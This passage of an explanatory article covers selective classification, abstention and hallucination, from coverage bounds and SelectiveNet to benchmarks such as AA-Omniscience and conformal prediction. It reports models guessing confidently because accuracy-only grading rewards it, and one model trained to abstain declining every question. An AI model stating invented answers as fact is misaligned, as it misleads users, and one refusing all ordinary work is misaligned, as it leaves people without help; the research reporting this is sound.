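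coverage ≥ 1 − (K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) ÷ m

With 100 possible limits and δ at 5%, the formula guarantees coverage of at least 28% after 100 examples, 93% after 1,000 and 99% after 10,000. This is a worst-case bound, and the parcel machine would usually do better. But the guarantee weakens quickly as the number of possible rules grows. With a million rules, the formula generally guarantees no coverage until the machine has been given nearly 700,000 examples.

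With infinitely many rules, the guaranteed coverage can be zero. El-Yaniv and Wiener constructed a case in which two classes of points lie on arcs that bulge towards each other, and a straight line separates them. However many examples the system has seen, some line fits them all and still puts the next point on the wrong side. A system that must never err therefore has to decline every new point, even though an ordinary classifier would soon make very few errors. But if the points come from a mixture of normal distributions, the guaranteed coverage of straight-line rules approaches 100% as examples accumulate.

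All these results require that the true rule is among the candidates and that every training label is correct. They don't cover cases like smudged postcodes, which no rule can always read correctly. For noisy data, El-Yaniv and Wiener, in *Agnostic Selective Classification*, therefore aim only to match the best available rule on the cases the system answers. Their method keeps every rule that makes nearly as few training errors as the best one, and answers only where they all agree.

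Checking every rule is impractical, so they tested an approximation. For each new case, they retrained the classifier while forcing it to give the opposite answer. If this barely increased its training errors, the training examples fit both answers almost equally well, and the system declined. On a standard diabetes dataset, a threshold on the classifier's ordinary score never got the error rate below 8%, however many cases the system declined. When they used the increase in training errors as the score instead, the error rate fell to zero as the system declined more cases. This method took much more computation because each case required retraining.

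### Adding a threshold or training to abstain

The simplest way to make a system abstain is to put a threshold on a finished model's confidence score. The alternative is to train the model to abstain. *SelectiveNet* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2019) illustrates the appeal of training with an exam that covers ten topics but lets students choose which five questions to answer. A student who studies only the five easiest topics will probably beat one who has to study all ten.

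SelectiveNet is a neural network with one output for the answer and another for whether to give it. Its training minimises the error on the cases it accepts, and adds a penalty if it accepts fewer than a target share. A third output, used only in training, answers every case. Without it, the network would settle on a subset of cases before it had learned useful features.

Geifman and El-Yaniv compared the two approaches on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories:

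| Coverage | Error with a threshold on a finished model | Error with SelectiveNet |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.79% | 6.79% |
| 90% | 2.89% | 2.43% |
| 80% | 1.05% | 0.86% |
| 70% | 0.42% | 0.32% |

At 80% coverage, the simple threshold lowers the error rate from 6.79% to 1.05%. SelectiveNet lowers it by only another 0.19 points, to 0.86%, or about 18% fewer errors than the threshold. Its special training also has to be repeated for each target coverage, while the threshold can be changed at any time.

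Both methods missed their coverage targets when Geifman and El-Yaniv relied on the training data. With a target of 75%, the simple threshold accepted 64% of new photographs and SelectiveNet accepted 80%. Setting the threshold on fresh cases corrects this and doesn't require marked answers, because coverage depends only on the scores. By Geifman and El-Yaniv's formula, 1,000 fresh cases are enough to keep coverage within about 4 points of the target with 95% probability. Limiting the error rate is harder and does require marked answers.

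Sarkar, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Leveraging Data to Say No* that many of today's large models can't be retrained, either because of their size or because they are available only as closed products. For systems that caption pictures, they use a separate, smaller model to score how well each caption matches its picture, and decline captions with low scores. The basic version worked poorly because the scores were unstable. It improved when they also compared the caption with those of similar pictures in a reference collection.

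Developers who can train a language model can use a newer method from Luo and colleagues, who had models state their confidence with each answer and based the reward on the area under the risk-coverage curve. A right answer earns points and a wrong one loses them, and the number of points rises with the answer's confidence rank. This gave a better trade-off between risk and coverage than training for accuracy or for calibration, including on kinds of task not used in training.

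### How far real systems are from the best possible

Declining a case can remove at most one error, which limits what any confidence score can achieve. If a system would get a share a of all cases right, its selective risk can be zero only up to a coverage of a. At a higher coverage φ, the risk is at least 1 − a/φ. The machine with three errors in ten could therefore make no errors up to 70% coverage, and its selective risk of 12.5% at 80% coverage is the lowest possible. Its risk is above the minimum only at 60% and 70% coverage, because its sixth most confident answer is wrong.

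Rabanser and Papernot measure the gap between real systems and this limit, and trace it to five sources:

- Some cases are unclear, like the smudged postcode. In their experiments, abstention worked less well on photographs that human labellers disagreed about.
- The model may be too weak for the task. Larger image classifiers came closer to the limit than small ones.
- The scores may rank the cases badly.
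- The test set may be small, so that chance affects both the threshold and the measured error.
- Training may have stopped short of the best solution, or the cases may have changed since. The gap widened as they distorted the test photographs more, and also when a cancer detector received tissue images from a different hospital.

No confidence score can close the part of the gap caused by unclear cases. The other causes are hard to separate, because a stronger model is often also better at ranking its answers.

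Recalibration does little to close the gap, because it usually doesn't change the ranking of the answers. Some methods make the ranking worse by giving many cases the same score. In Rabanser and Papernot's tests on photographs, the most common recalibration method greatly improved calibration but barely changed the gap. An ensemble of five networks narrowed the gap most.

They also suggest testing whether a better ranking is possible by training a second model to predict the first one's mistakes. If the second model predicts those mistakes better than the first model's own confidence scores do, the scores are missing information that a developer could use.

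### A test on scientific claims

*Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) tested abstention on scientific questions. A language model splits each claim into conditions that must hold for it to be true. A second model compares each condition with the evidence, and the system combines the results into a verdict and a confidence score.

On SciFact, a set of scientific claims, the version with GPT-5.2 was wrong 60.5% of the time when it answered every claim, 55.9% when it answered 90% of them and 50.6% when it answered 80%. The last figure is the lowest possible for a system with that accuracy, so nearly all the verdicts it withheld were wrong, but so were about half of those it gave. A weak system can't become reliable by abstaining unless it declines most of the work.

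The SciFact result is also less general than it looks. When Abdaljalil and colleagues switched off the evidence check, the system gave every claim the same default verdict and scored 100%, which is possible only if that verdict was right for every claim in the test. They call this score degenerate and warn against reading it as perfect reasoning.

On PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research, abstention at 80% coverage raised the error rate of all six models compared with answering everything. For GPT-5.2 it rose from 65.0% to 65.6%, and for GPT-4o mini from 51.5% to 56.0%. This conflicts with the paper's conclusion that abstention substantially reduces errors at moderate coverage. One possible reason is that the confidence score depends only on the condition with the clearest evidence, so a question can score highly even if the evidence on its other conditions is unclear. The increase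 doesn't show in the area under the curve, which for GPT-5.2 was 0.46, well below its error rate at full coverage.

### The cost of declining

Low selective risk (the error rate on answered cases) and high coverage (the share of cases answered) are each easy to achieve alone. A system that declines every case makes no errors, and one that answers only the easiest few can have a very low selective risk while leaving nearly all the work to someone else. A system can also reach full coverage simply by answering everything.

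Suppose the post office can choose between two machines. The first reads 20% of the mail with a 0.5% error rate, and the second reads 95% with a 2% error rate. Out of 1,000 envelopes, the first makes one error and leaves 800 for the clerk, while the second makes 19 errors and leaves 50. If an error costs 1 and declining an envelope costs c, the total costs are 1 + 800c and 19 + 50c. The first machine is the better choice only if c is below 0.024, about a fortieth of the cost of an error. If c is 0.1, the first machine costs more than three times as much as the second.

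Even the two figures together leave out whose envelopes the machine declines, and these may come mostly from one group of people.

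## Why do language models guess, and are they learning to abstain?

A language model can abstain by writing "I don't know", but it often makes up an answer instead. In November 2025, researchers asked three chatbots what PGGB stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek offered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, because PGGB stands for the Production Guild of Great Britain.

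A hallucination is a plausible falsehood that a model states as fact. Hallucinations make a model's weak areas hard to notice because an invented answer reads just like a correct one.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, who work or worked at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, argued in an influential 2025 paper, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, that early training makes some false statements almost unavoidable and that the usual tests then reward models for guessing. Nature published a revised version in April 2026, titled *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

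### Facts that appear only once

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. It learns spelling and grammar well because they follow patterns that recur often. Birthdays follow no pattern, so the model can't work out one that isn't in the text. But it has learned that a date usually follows "was born on", so it produces a date. A model that always wrote "I don't know" would never state a falsehood, but it would be very bad at predicting text.

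To estimate how often this happens, Kalai and colleagues use a method that goes back to Alan Turing. It uses the share of observations that are the only one of their kind to estimate the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind. If a birdwatcher records 1,000 birds, and 50 of them are the only ones of their species on the list, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 50 in 1,000, or 5%.

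The same holds for facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, then about 20% of the birthdays that come up later won't be in the text. A random guess at one of these is wrong 364 times out of 365, so a freshly pretrained model should hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthdays.

This result is a special case of a more general one, which compares writing true statements with recognising them. Suppose someone uses the model as a classifier that calls a statement valid if the model gives it a high enough probability. Half the test statements are valid and half are errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

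error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when classifying − (valid statements ÷ possible errors) − δ

where δ measures a mismatch between the model's probabilities and the training text, which pretraining tends to make small. For birthdays, the number of possible errors is also far larger than the number of valid statements, so the last two terms hardly matter. If nothing distinguishes true birthdays from false ones, the classifier is wrong about half the time, and nearly all the birthdays the model writes are wrong.

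The proofs assume training text without errors, so real models may do worse. Not every hallucination occurs because a fact appears only once in the training text. Models miscount the letters in a word because they process text in chunks rather than letters. They have also often invented references to books and articles, although most publications are mentioned in several places.

The bound also applies only to models fresh from pretraining. Later training can teach a model to say "I don't know", so hallucination isn't inevitable. The second half of the explanation is about why this later training hasn't solved the problem.

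### Grading that rewards a guess

Most tests of language models mark each answer right or wrong and count "I don't know" as wrong. A student taking such an exam should never leave a question blank, because even a 10% chance of a point is better than none. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten influential benchmarks gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. "I don't know" may score lower on the tenth than an answer that contains factual errors.

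Two OpenAI models show what this does to a ranking. These are their results on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

o4-mini scores higher than GPT-5-mini on accuracy alone, but it makes nearly four times as many errors. Its higher accuracy doesn't seem to reflect more knowledge, because when the researchers told both models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini got 20.2%.

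The usual remedy is to take away points for wrong answers. A right answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t), where t is the confidence that the tester wants the model to have before it answers. If the model's answer has a chance p of being right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. With t at 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. A model that is 80% sure can expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points from answering, while one that is 70% sure can expect to lose 0.2. This is Chow's rule with the cost of abstaining set at 1 − t. Ordinary accuracy is the case where t is 0 and any guess is worthwhile.

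### Stating the penalty in the question

Testers who penalize wrong answers have usually not stated the penalty in the question. Kalai and colleagues propose "open-rubric" evaluation, which puts the scoring rule in the question. For example, the question may say that a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, so the model should abstain if it is less than 50% sure. Testers can add such a rule to existing benchmarks and raise the penalty to see whether the model abstains more often.

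They tested this on SimpleQA with a simple safeguard. The model answers each question twice and then judges whether its two answers agree. If they don't, it says "I don't know". Without any scoring rule in the question, the safeguard had these effects (the shares of wrong answers follow from the published scores):

| Model | Right, without check | Right, with check | Wrong, without check | Wrong, with check |
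|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check removed a third of Claude's errors and about two-thirds of the other models' errors. But it also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who wanted to top an accuracy ranking would leave it out.

When the question stated a penalty of 1, the check raised all four scores. Stating the penalty also helped without the check. It raised Grok 4's score under that penalty from 0.02 to 0.22.

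When the question stated that there was no penalty, the researchers replaced the check with a different one, in which the model chose the better of its two answers and never abstained. They report that this version also helped slightly. The result shows that a system can turn abstention off when told to guess, but because the model never abstained, it doesn't show that abstaining has stopped lowering accuracy.

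Without the check, all four models scored below zero at the high penalties of 3 and 9, even though they were told the penalty. A program that never answered would have scored higher.

### How far incentives explain guessing

Kalai and colleagues concede that people rarely state a penalty for wrong answers when they ask a chatbot something. A model could learn to be careful when the question mentions a penalty and still guess in ordinary conversation. A test could instead apply suitable penalties without stating them, to measure whether the model can judge the stakes itself. But someone would then have to decide how bad each error is, since inventing the load limit of a lift does more harm than inventing the meaning of an acronym.

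Even as models learn more and search the web, some questions will always be unanswerable, such as the birthday of someone who has never made it public, and accuracy scores will keep rewarding guesses at them.

It is harder to show that grading causes the guessing, because nobody has changed the major benchmarks and watched what developers do. Training experiments provide some evidence. In early experiments reported in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) trained three small models with two kinds of reward. One treated wrong answers and abstentions alike, as most benchmarks do, and the other penalised wrong answers. They then tested the models on two sets of questions, using a score that penalised errors. The models trained with penalties did better in all six comparisons. So right-or-wrong rewards can teach models to guess, at least small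 ones.

### Where current models stand

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a benchmark that penalises guessing. They work at Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The original version had 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics, from law to software engineering. The instructions tell models to answer only if they are confident, and models can't look anything up. The net score is

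100 × (right − wrong) ÷ all questions

so a wrong answer cancels out a right one, as in the scoring rule with t at 0.5. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all answers that are not fully correct, including partly correct answers and abstentions. It measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a right one.

When the benchmark came out in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, the score a program would get by always abstaining. The best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8.

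By early December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had the top score on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, at 67, with an accuracy of 79%. The difference between the two figures means that it got about 12% of all questions wrong. The table compares it with two models from the launch. Some figures in the table are calculated from the others.

| Model | Results from | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score |
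|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | November 2025 | 39% | 49% | 81% | −10 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | November 2025 | 36% | 31% | 48% | 4.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December 2026 | 79% | 12% | 57% | 67 |

In the meantime, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy. This lowered most models' scores, so the table probably understates the improvement in net score.

But Fable 5.2 leads because it knows more, not because it guesses less. It failed to answer about 21% of the questions correctly, and in more than half of those cases (about 12% of all questions) it gave a wrong answer. Claude 4.1 Opus gave a wrong answer in slightly under half of its failures. Someone who asks Fable 5.2 a question from this benchmark is much less likely to get a false answer than they would have been a year earlier, but mainly because it can answer more of the questions.

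Other recent Claude models show the same tendency. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 was slightly more accurate than Fable 5 (67.2% against 65.4%) but had a higher hallucination rate (72.6% against 63.6%), and the two changes cancelled out in the net score. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*, Claude Opus 5 had a better net score than its predecessor, but its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50%.

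By contrast, the hallucination rate of Google's models has fallen. Gemini 3 Pro's rate was 88% in late 2025, according to *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro boast best-in-class multimodal reasoning*. Gemini 4 Carbon's is 4%, the lowest on the current list. The change in the questions is unlikely to explain such a large drop.

A model that can answer few questions correctly can also get a low hallucination rate by abstaining on the rest. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate, at 8%. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score is below those of the three best Fable 5.2 settings, which implies that Gemini answers at most about two-thirds of the questions correctly.

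Which of the two leading models is better depends on how much an error matters. Suppose Gemini 4 Carbon gets 60% of the questions right. A hallucination rate of 4% on the other 40% means it would get 1.6% of all questions wrong. With a penalty of 1 per error, Fable 5.2 would score 67 and Gemini about 58. With a penalty of 3, Fable would score 43 and Gemini about 55. Someone looking for ideas to check later might prefer Fable, while someone who can't check the answers might prefer Gemini.

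Benchmarks also can't fully explain why models guess, because hallucination rates vary widely between models whose developers compete on much the same leaderboards. In November 2025, the rate was 26% for Claude 4.5 Haiku and 81% for GPT-5. Right-or-wrong grading may push developers towards models that guess, but developers can clearly resist that pressure.

### Questions that have no answer

Every question in AA-Omniscience has a right answer, so abstaining on one signals a gap in the model's knowledge. People also ask questions that nobody could answer as they stand. "What colour is my neighbour's front door?" leaves out necessary information, and "When did Australia join the European Union?" rests on a false premise. The 2025 benchmark AbstentionBench tests whether models abstain on questions like these.

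When a question leaves out the information needed to answer it, "I don't know" is often the correct answer, so ordinary right-or-wrong grading can reward it. For example, one existing test describes two people of different religions running from a bombing and asks which one probably planted the bomb. The answer marked correct is that there is no way to know.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, cite large evaluations in which even leading models failed to abstain reliably from unanswerable questions, and neither larger models nor longer reasoning reliably fixed this. They then looked for the cause inside ten small and medium-sized models. Parts of the earlier layers pushed towards answering, and when a question was unanswerable, parts of the later layers pushed towards abstaining, but often too weakly to reverse the decision. On average, the models leaned towards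 answering 27% of the unanswerable questions. A small classifier that read the relevant parts of the network made better decisions than the models did, so the models had some of the information needed to abstain, but it had too little effect on their decisions.

### Rewarding "I don't know"

Developers can teach abstention with reinforcement learning, in which a model answers many practice questions and training makes highly rewarded answers more likely. A common scheme gives 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and r for "I don't know". An answer with a chance p of being right scores 2p − 1 on average, so answering scores better than abstaining only if p is above (1 + r)/2. With r at 0.3, the model should answer only when it is more than 65% sure.

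Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, used this scheme on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. With r at 0.3, one model, Qwen-3-4B, gave wrong answers to 10.3% of the questions, down from 32.5%. But its right answers also fell, from 67.5% to 48.0%, because it now declined 41% of the questions, so it lost almost as many right answers as it avoided wrong ones. These figures are rough because the test set had only about 100 questions.

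A smaller model, Granite-3.3-2B, learned to decline every question under the same reward, which makes answering worthwhile only above 65% confidence. The model was right about 47% of the time, so declining everything was reasonable if it couldn't tell its right answers from its wrong ones. With r at −0.25, which lowers the threshold to 37.5%, it declined only 7% of questions.

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) had better results with a different reward in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*. A second model compares each answer with documents from the web. The answer earns 1 if nothing in it contradicts the documents and 0 otherwise, so "I don't know" always earns 1. This reward alone would teach the model being trained to decline every question, so training also penalises it for moving too far from its original behaviour.

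On PopQA, a set of questions about mostly obscure facts, training cut Qwen3-8B's wrong answers from 71.2% to 26.8% of all questions. The trained model declined 55.2% of the questions, yet its share of right answers fell only from about 20% to 18%. It was as accurate as before when told to guess, so training hadn't erased its knowledge. It was still far from reliable, as about 60% of the answers it gave were wrong. The penalty for change also needed careful tuning, because the model learned to give short, uninformative replies when the penalty was too weak.

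Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that a model already shows occasionally. On mathematics problems with open-ended answers, Granite-3.3-2B almost never said "I don't know" before training, so it was never rewarded for doing so and didn't learn to. Jha and colleagues therefore trained the model on examples that contained "I don't know" before reinforcement learning. After that it declined 39% of the problems. Its wrong answers fell from about 50% to 26%, but its right answers also fell, from about 50% to 35%.

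### Does the training beat a threshold?

A simpler alternative to training a model to abstain is to leave it unchanged and withhold answers whose confidence score falls below a threshold. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) compared the two approaches when both answered the same share of questions, using three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and three sets of factual questions.

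In one comparison, about 27% of the answers from TruthRL, a leading method that rewards abstention, were wrong on average, against 31% for the original models with a threshold on semantic entropy. But TruthRL was no better at choosing which questions to decline. About 84% of the questions it declined were ones the original model would have got wrong, compared with 85% for the threshold. TruthRL's advantage came from giving more right answers, because the training had also improved the models' accuracy.

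Zhang and colleagues therefore trained the same models for accuracy alone, with no reward for abstaining, and then set a threshold on the score from a probe. The average error rate fell to about 26%, 1.5 points lower than TruthRL's. The threshold won narrowly, doing better in 17 of 27 comparisons. Its advantage came from one of the three models, and TruthRL was ahead by 0.3 points on average on the other two. The threshold beat two other abstention-training methods by 8 and 9 points.

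The threshold is also easier to adjust. Even retraining TruthRL with different rewards for abstention changed its coverage by less than five percentage points in eight of nine cases. But training for accuracy often made the models' own confidence scores less informative. A probe avoided most of this problem, but only because the researchers refitted it after the training.

Terven and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with Qwen3-14B. They tried several variations of reinforcement learning, and none was clearly better than the others. They also trained a separate selector to decide which of the unchanged model's answers to release. On the TriviaQA set of trivia questions, the selector released answers to 30.9% of the questions, and 14.5% of those answers were wrong. A threshold on the model's own judgment of its answers released only 20.2%, and 23.0% of those were wrong.

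The selector did much worse on NQ-Open, a second set of factual questions that it hadn't trained on. It released answers to 9.5% of the questions, and 43% of those answers were marked wrong. Some of them were actually correct, but the automatic marking had missed this. Even after the researchers corrected the marking errors they found in a sample, the selector did no better than a program that always outputs "I don't know".

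## Can the error rate be bounded, and for whom does the bound hold?

Abstention can lower the error rate, but a low error rate in a test may be due to luck. A post office that wants no more than one letter in a thousand to go astray needs an upper limit on its machine's true error rate and needs to know which letters that limit covers.

The simplest limit comes from a test without errors. Suppose the machine reads 300 randomly chosen envelopes correctly. If its true error rate were 1%, the chance of this would be about 5% (0.99³⁰⁰), and at any higher rate the chance would be smaller. The staff can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. In general, n tests without an error give a 95% upper limit of about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. To support a limit of 0.01%, the machine has to read 30,000 envelopes without a mistake. If it makes three mistakes in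 300 envelopes, the observed rate is 1%, but the 95% upper limit is about 2.6%.

The rule assumes independent tests on a random sample of the mail the machine will handle, and it applies only to that mail as a whole. If 1% of letters have Portuguese addresses, a sample of 300 contains about three of them. Even if the machine reads all three correctly, the upper limit on its error rate for Portuguese addresses is 63%.

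### Prediction sets

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues began to develop in the late 1990s, starts from a target error rate and adjusts the system's output to meet it. The output is a prediction set, a list of possible answers. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, explain the most common version, split conformal prediction. For a machine that reads handwritten digits, with a target of 10%, it works like this:

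1. Staff collect 999 digits that the machine did not see in training and label each with the right answer. These are the calibration cases.
2. They give each case a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the machine assigned to the right digit. A high score means that the machine was badly wrong.
3. They sort the scores and take the 900th smallest as the cutoff. Suppose it is 0.85.
4. For each new digit, the machine lists every answer whose score would be no higher than the cutoff. Here that means every answer with a probability of at least 15%.

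If the machine gives 97% to a 7, the list contains only the 7. If it gives 50% to a 1 and 45% to a 7, the list contains both.

These lists contain the right digit at least 90% of the time on average. When the new digit's score is ranked with the 999 others, it is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places, so it has a 900 in 1,000 chance of being among the 900 lowest. A score among the 900 lowest is no higher than the cutoff, so the right digit is on the list.

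The argument assumes only exchangeability, which means that the 1,000 digits were equally likely to arrive in any order. Random draws from the same mail satisfy this assumption. The machine doesn't have to be accurate or well calibrated, but a bad machine produces long lists. If its scores were random noise, the lists would still meet the target, but they would be useless because they would contain nine of the ten digits on average.

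The 90% is also an average over possible calibration sets. Angelopoulos and Bates calculate that a single set of 1,000 cases typically gives a figure between 88% and 92%.

A manager might let the machine handle every digit with a one-item list and send the others to the clerk, but the guarantee doesn't cover this use. If 800 of 1,000 digits have one-item lists and all 100 misses fall among them, the machine misreads 12.5% of the digits it handles alone.

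### A guaranteed threshold for abstention

To bound the selective risk, staff need a method that counts errors only among the cases the system answers. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, provide one. They rank the calibration cases by confidence, try a threshold, and count the errors among the cases above it. If m cases pass and k of them are wrong, the upper limit b on the true error rate is the solution of

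Σ (from j = 0 to k) C(m, j) bʲ (1 − b)^(m − j) = δ

where C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j cases out of m, and δ is the accepted chance that the limit is too low. With no errors and δ at 5%, this gives the rule of three. The method then raises or lowers the threshold, depending on whether the limit is above or below the target, and repeats.

Each new threshold is another chance to be misled by luck. With 5,000 calibration cases, the method tries 13 thresholds, so it calculates each limit with δ/13 instead of δ.

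Geifman and El-Yaniv set δ to 0.1% and tested the method on the CIFAR-10 photographs. With a target error rate of 1%, the classifier answered 79% of new photographs and got 0.9% of those wrong. With a target of 5%, it answered 96% and got 4.9% wrong. On ImageNet, a much harder set, they could guarantee an error rate of 2% while the classifier answered almost 60% of the photographs, though an answer counted as right if any of its five best guesses was correct.

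Some errors are a matter of degree. A program that marks growths in images of the gut may find most of a growth but miss its edge. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) extends conformal prediction to bound the average size of such errors. With 1,000 calibration images and a target of 10%, the program marks as few pixels as it can while missing an average of no more than 9.91% of each growth in those images. The limit is slightly below 10% to allow for the unknown error on the next image. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the program missed an average of 9.87% of each growth in the images not used for calibration.

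This method requires a loss that never rises as the system becomes more cautious. For example, marking more pixels can't increase the share of a growth that the program misses. But selective risk can rise when a system answers less, as it did for the machine whose risk rose from 12.5% to 16.7% when coverage dropped from 80% to 60%. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that for losses that can rise in this way, the bound can fail by almost any amount.

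In *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, Angelopoulos (2026) shows that if removing one calibration case hardly moves the threshold, the true risk can exceed the target only slightly. Tightening the target by that amount restores the guarantee. In a test with 1,000 ImageNet photographs and a target accuracy of 90%, a correction of about 0.6 percentage points raised accuracy from just below 90% to just above it. Angelopoulos estimates the size of the correction by resampling the calibration data, and leaves it to future work to prove that this estimate is reliable.

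Geifman and El-Yaniv's limit holds for the chosen threshold with probability at least 1 − δ, while conformal methods control the error rate on average over possible calibrations. A post office that calibrates its machine once and runs it for years may prefer the first, because it cannot average out the effect of an unrepresentative calibration sample.

### A good average with a bad group

All these bounds are marginal guarantees, which hold on average over all cases. A conditional guarantee holds within each group or for each input.

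If one group makes up nine-tenths of all cases, prediction sets can meet a 90% marginal guarantee while containing the right answer for 94% of cases in that group and only 54% of the rest (0.9 × 94 + 0.1 × 54 = 90), or even for 100% of that group and none of the rest.

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, give the example of a doctor who tells each patient a range for how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. The ranges may be right for 95% of patients overall but wrong for all those under 25, who gain nothing from the ranges being accurate for older patients.

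The choice of score can make this better or worse. According to Angelopoulos and Bates, the score in the digit example gives the shortest lists on average but tends to miss too often in hard groups and too rarely in easy ones. Another score adds up the machine's probabilities, from the most likely answer down, until it reaches the right one. This tends to produce longer lists for hard cases, but it doesn't guarantee coverage for any particular group. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) points out the same problem in language models, where easy prompts can get more than the coverage promised by a marginal guarantee and hard prompts can get less.

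### Why no bound can hold for every input

The doctor's patients would like the 95% to apply to each of them. Vovk in 2012, and Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman in 2014, proved that no useful method can guarantee this without assumptions about the data. If a method's ranges are valid at every input, whatever the data look like, their average length is infinite at almost every input that doesn't recur.

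Suppose the doctor records each patient's age, weight and blood pressure so precisely that no two patients are identical. The calibration data then contain nobody exactly like the next patient. Similar patients may have responded well to the drug, but people with exactly this combination of measurements could respond completely differently, and the data would almost certainly not show it. A range that has to be valid whether or not they respond differently must include every possible response.

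If inputs recur, as on a form with only 20 possible combinations of answers, the doctor can collect enough patients for each combination. Alternatively, the doctor can assume that similar patients respond similarly. The ranges can then become approximately right for each patient as data accumulate, but this guarantee depends on how well the assumption holds.

Barber and colleagues asked whether it is possible to make a weaker promise of 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of patients. A crude way to do this is to give everyone a 99.5% range. The ranges are then wrong for at most 0.5% of all patients, so even if all of those patients belong to one group that makes up a tenth of the total, the ranges are wrong for at most 5% of that group. But if prediction errors follow a bell curve, 99.5% ranges are 43% wider than 95% ranges, and they can be much wider if a few prediction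 errors are very large.

They proved that essentially nothing beats this crude method. "Every group" includes groups with very complicated boundaries. If the ranges are wrong for 5% of patients, someone could in principle draw a boundary around all of those patients and an equal number of others, and half the ranges in that group would be wrong. So a method that protects every such group has to make errors rare everywhere.

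### Bounds for groups chosen in advance

Guarantees become practical once someone decides which groups they should cover. The simplest way is to run the conformal procedure separately for each group. Staff calibrate one cutoff on typed addresses and another on handwritten ones, and the machine applies the cutoff that matches each envelope. Each group then has its own 90% guarantee.

The data requirement applies to each group separately. If one group needs 1,000 calibration cases, the 720 combinations of sex, skin type, age, hospital and scanner from the earlier example need 720,000. A group with fewer than nine cases can't have a useful 90% guarantee, because there are too few scores to set a cutoff, so the list has to include every answer. With nine cases the guarantee holds on average, but one calibration in 20 would leave the group with coverage below 72%.

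Using a separate cutoff for each group also requires knowing which group a case belongs to, which is a problem when the group depends on the answer, as with a guarantee for people who have cancer. Testing each possible answer against its own cutoff solves this. A scan's list includes "cancer" if the score for that answer is no higher than the cutoff from calibration scans that showed cancer. The lists then contain the right answer for at least 90% of people with cancer, however rare the disease is. This guarantee would suit the skin-lesion classifiers that did worst on melanoma.

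Groups often overlap. A 30-year-old woman with diabetes belongs to at least three. Barber and colleagues give her the widest range that any of her groups requires, which protects all the groups at once. This works well if the collection of groups is simple compared with the amount of data. For example, it works for groups of similar patients when the doctor has ten measurements for each of many thousands of patients. When the measurements outnumber the patients by more than two to one, the doctor is left with the crude method.

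*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduces multicalibration, which can cover far more groups. It requires predictions to be calibrated within every group in a chosen collection. The paper gives the example of a lender who predicts the same low chance of repayment for everyone in a poor district. The prediction may be right for the district on average, but it is too low for the residents who could repay. If those residents form a group in the collection, multicalibration requires the lender to raise its predictions for them.

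The algorithm looks for a group and a prediction level where the predictions are off by more than a set tolerance, shifts those predictions, and repeats until no such group and level remain. If System B from the earlier example reports 90% confidence in every answer, and its 200 weak cases form one of the groups in the collection, the algorithm would lower its confidence on those cases to about 50% and raise it on the others to nearly 100%. B would still make the same errors, but an ordinary confidence threshold would catch them.

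The collection of groups can be specified by a type of rule instead of a list. For example, it can include every group defined by the values of four recorded attributes. With 50 yes-or-no attributes, there are about 3.7 million such groups, though the guarantee leaves out those below a minimum size. A guarantee for every possible group is again unattainable because it would require essentially perfect predictions.

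In the simplest version of their analysis, a sufficient number of calibration cases is proportional to

log(number of groups) ÷ (tolerance⁶ × smallest group's share⁶)

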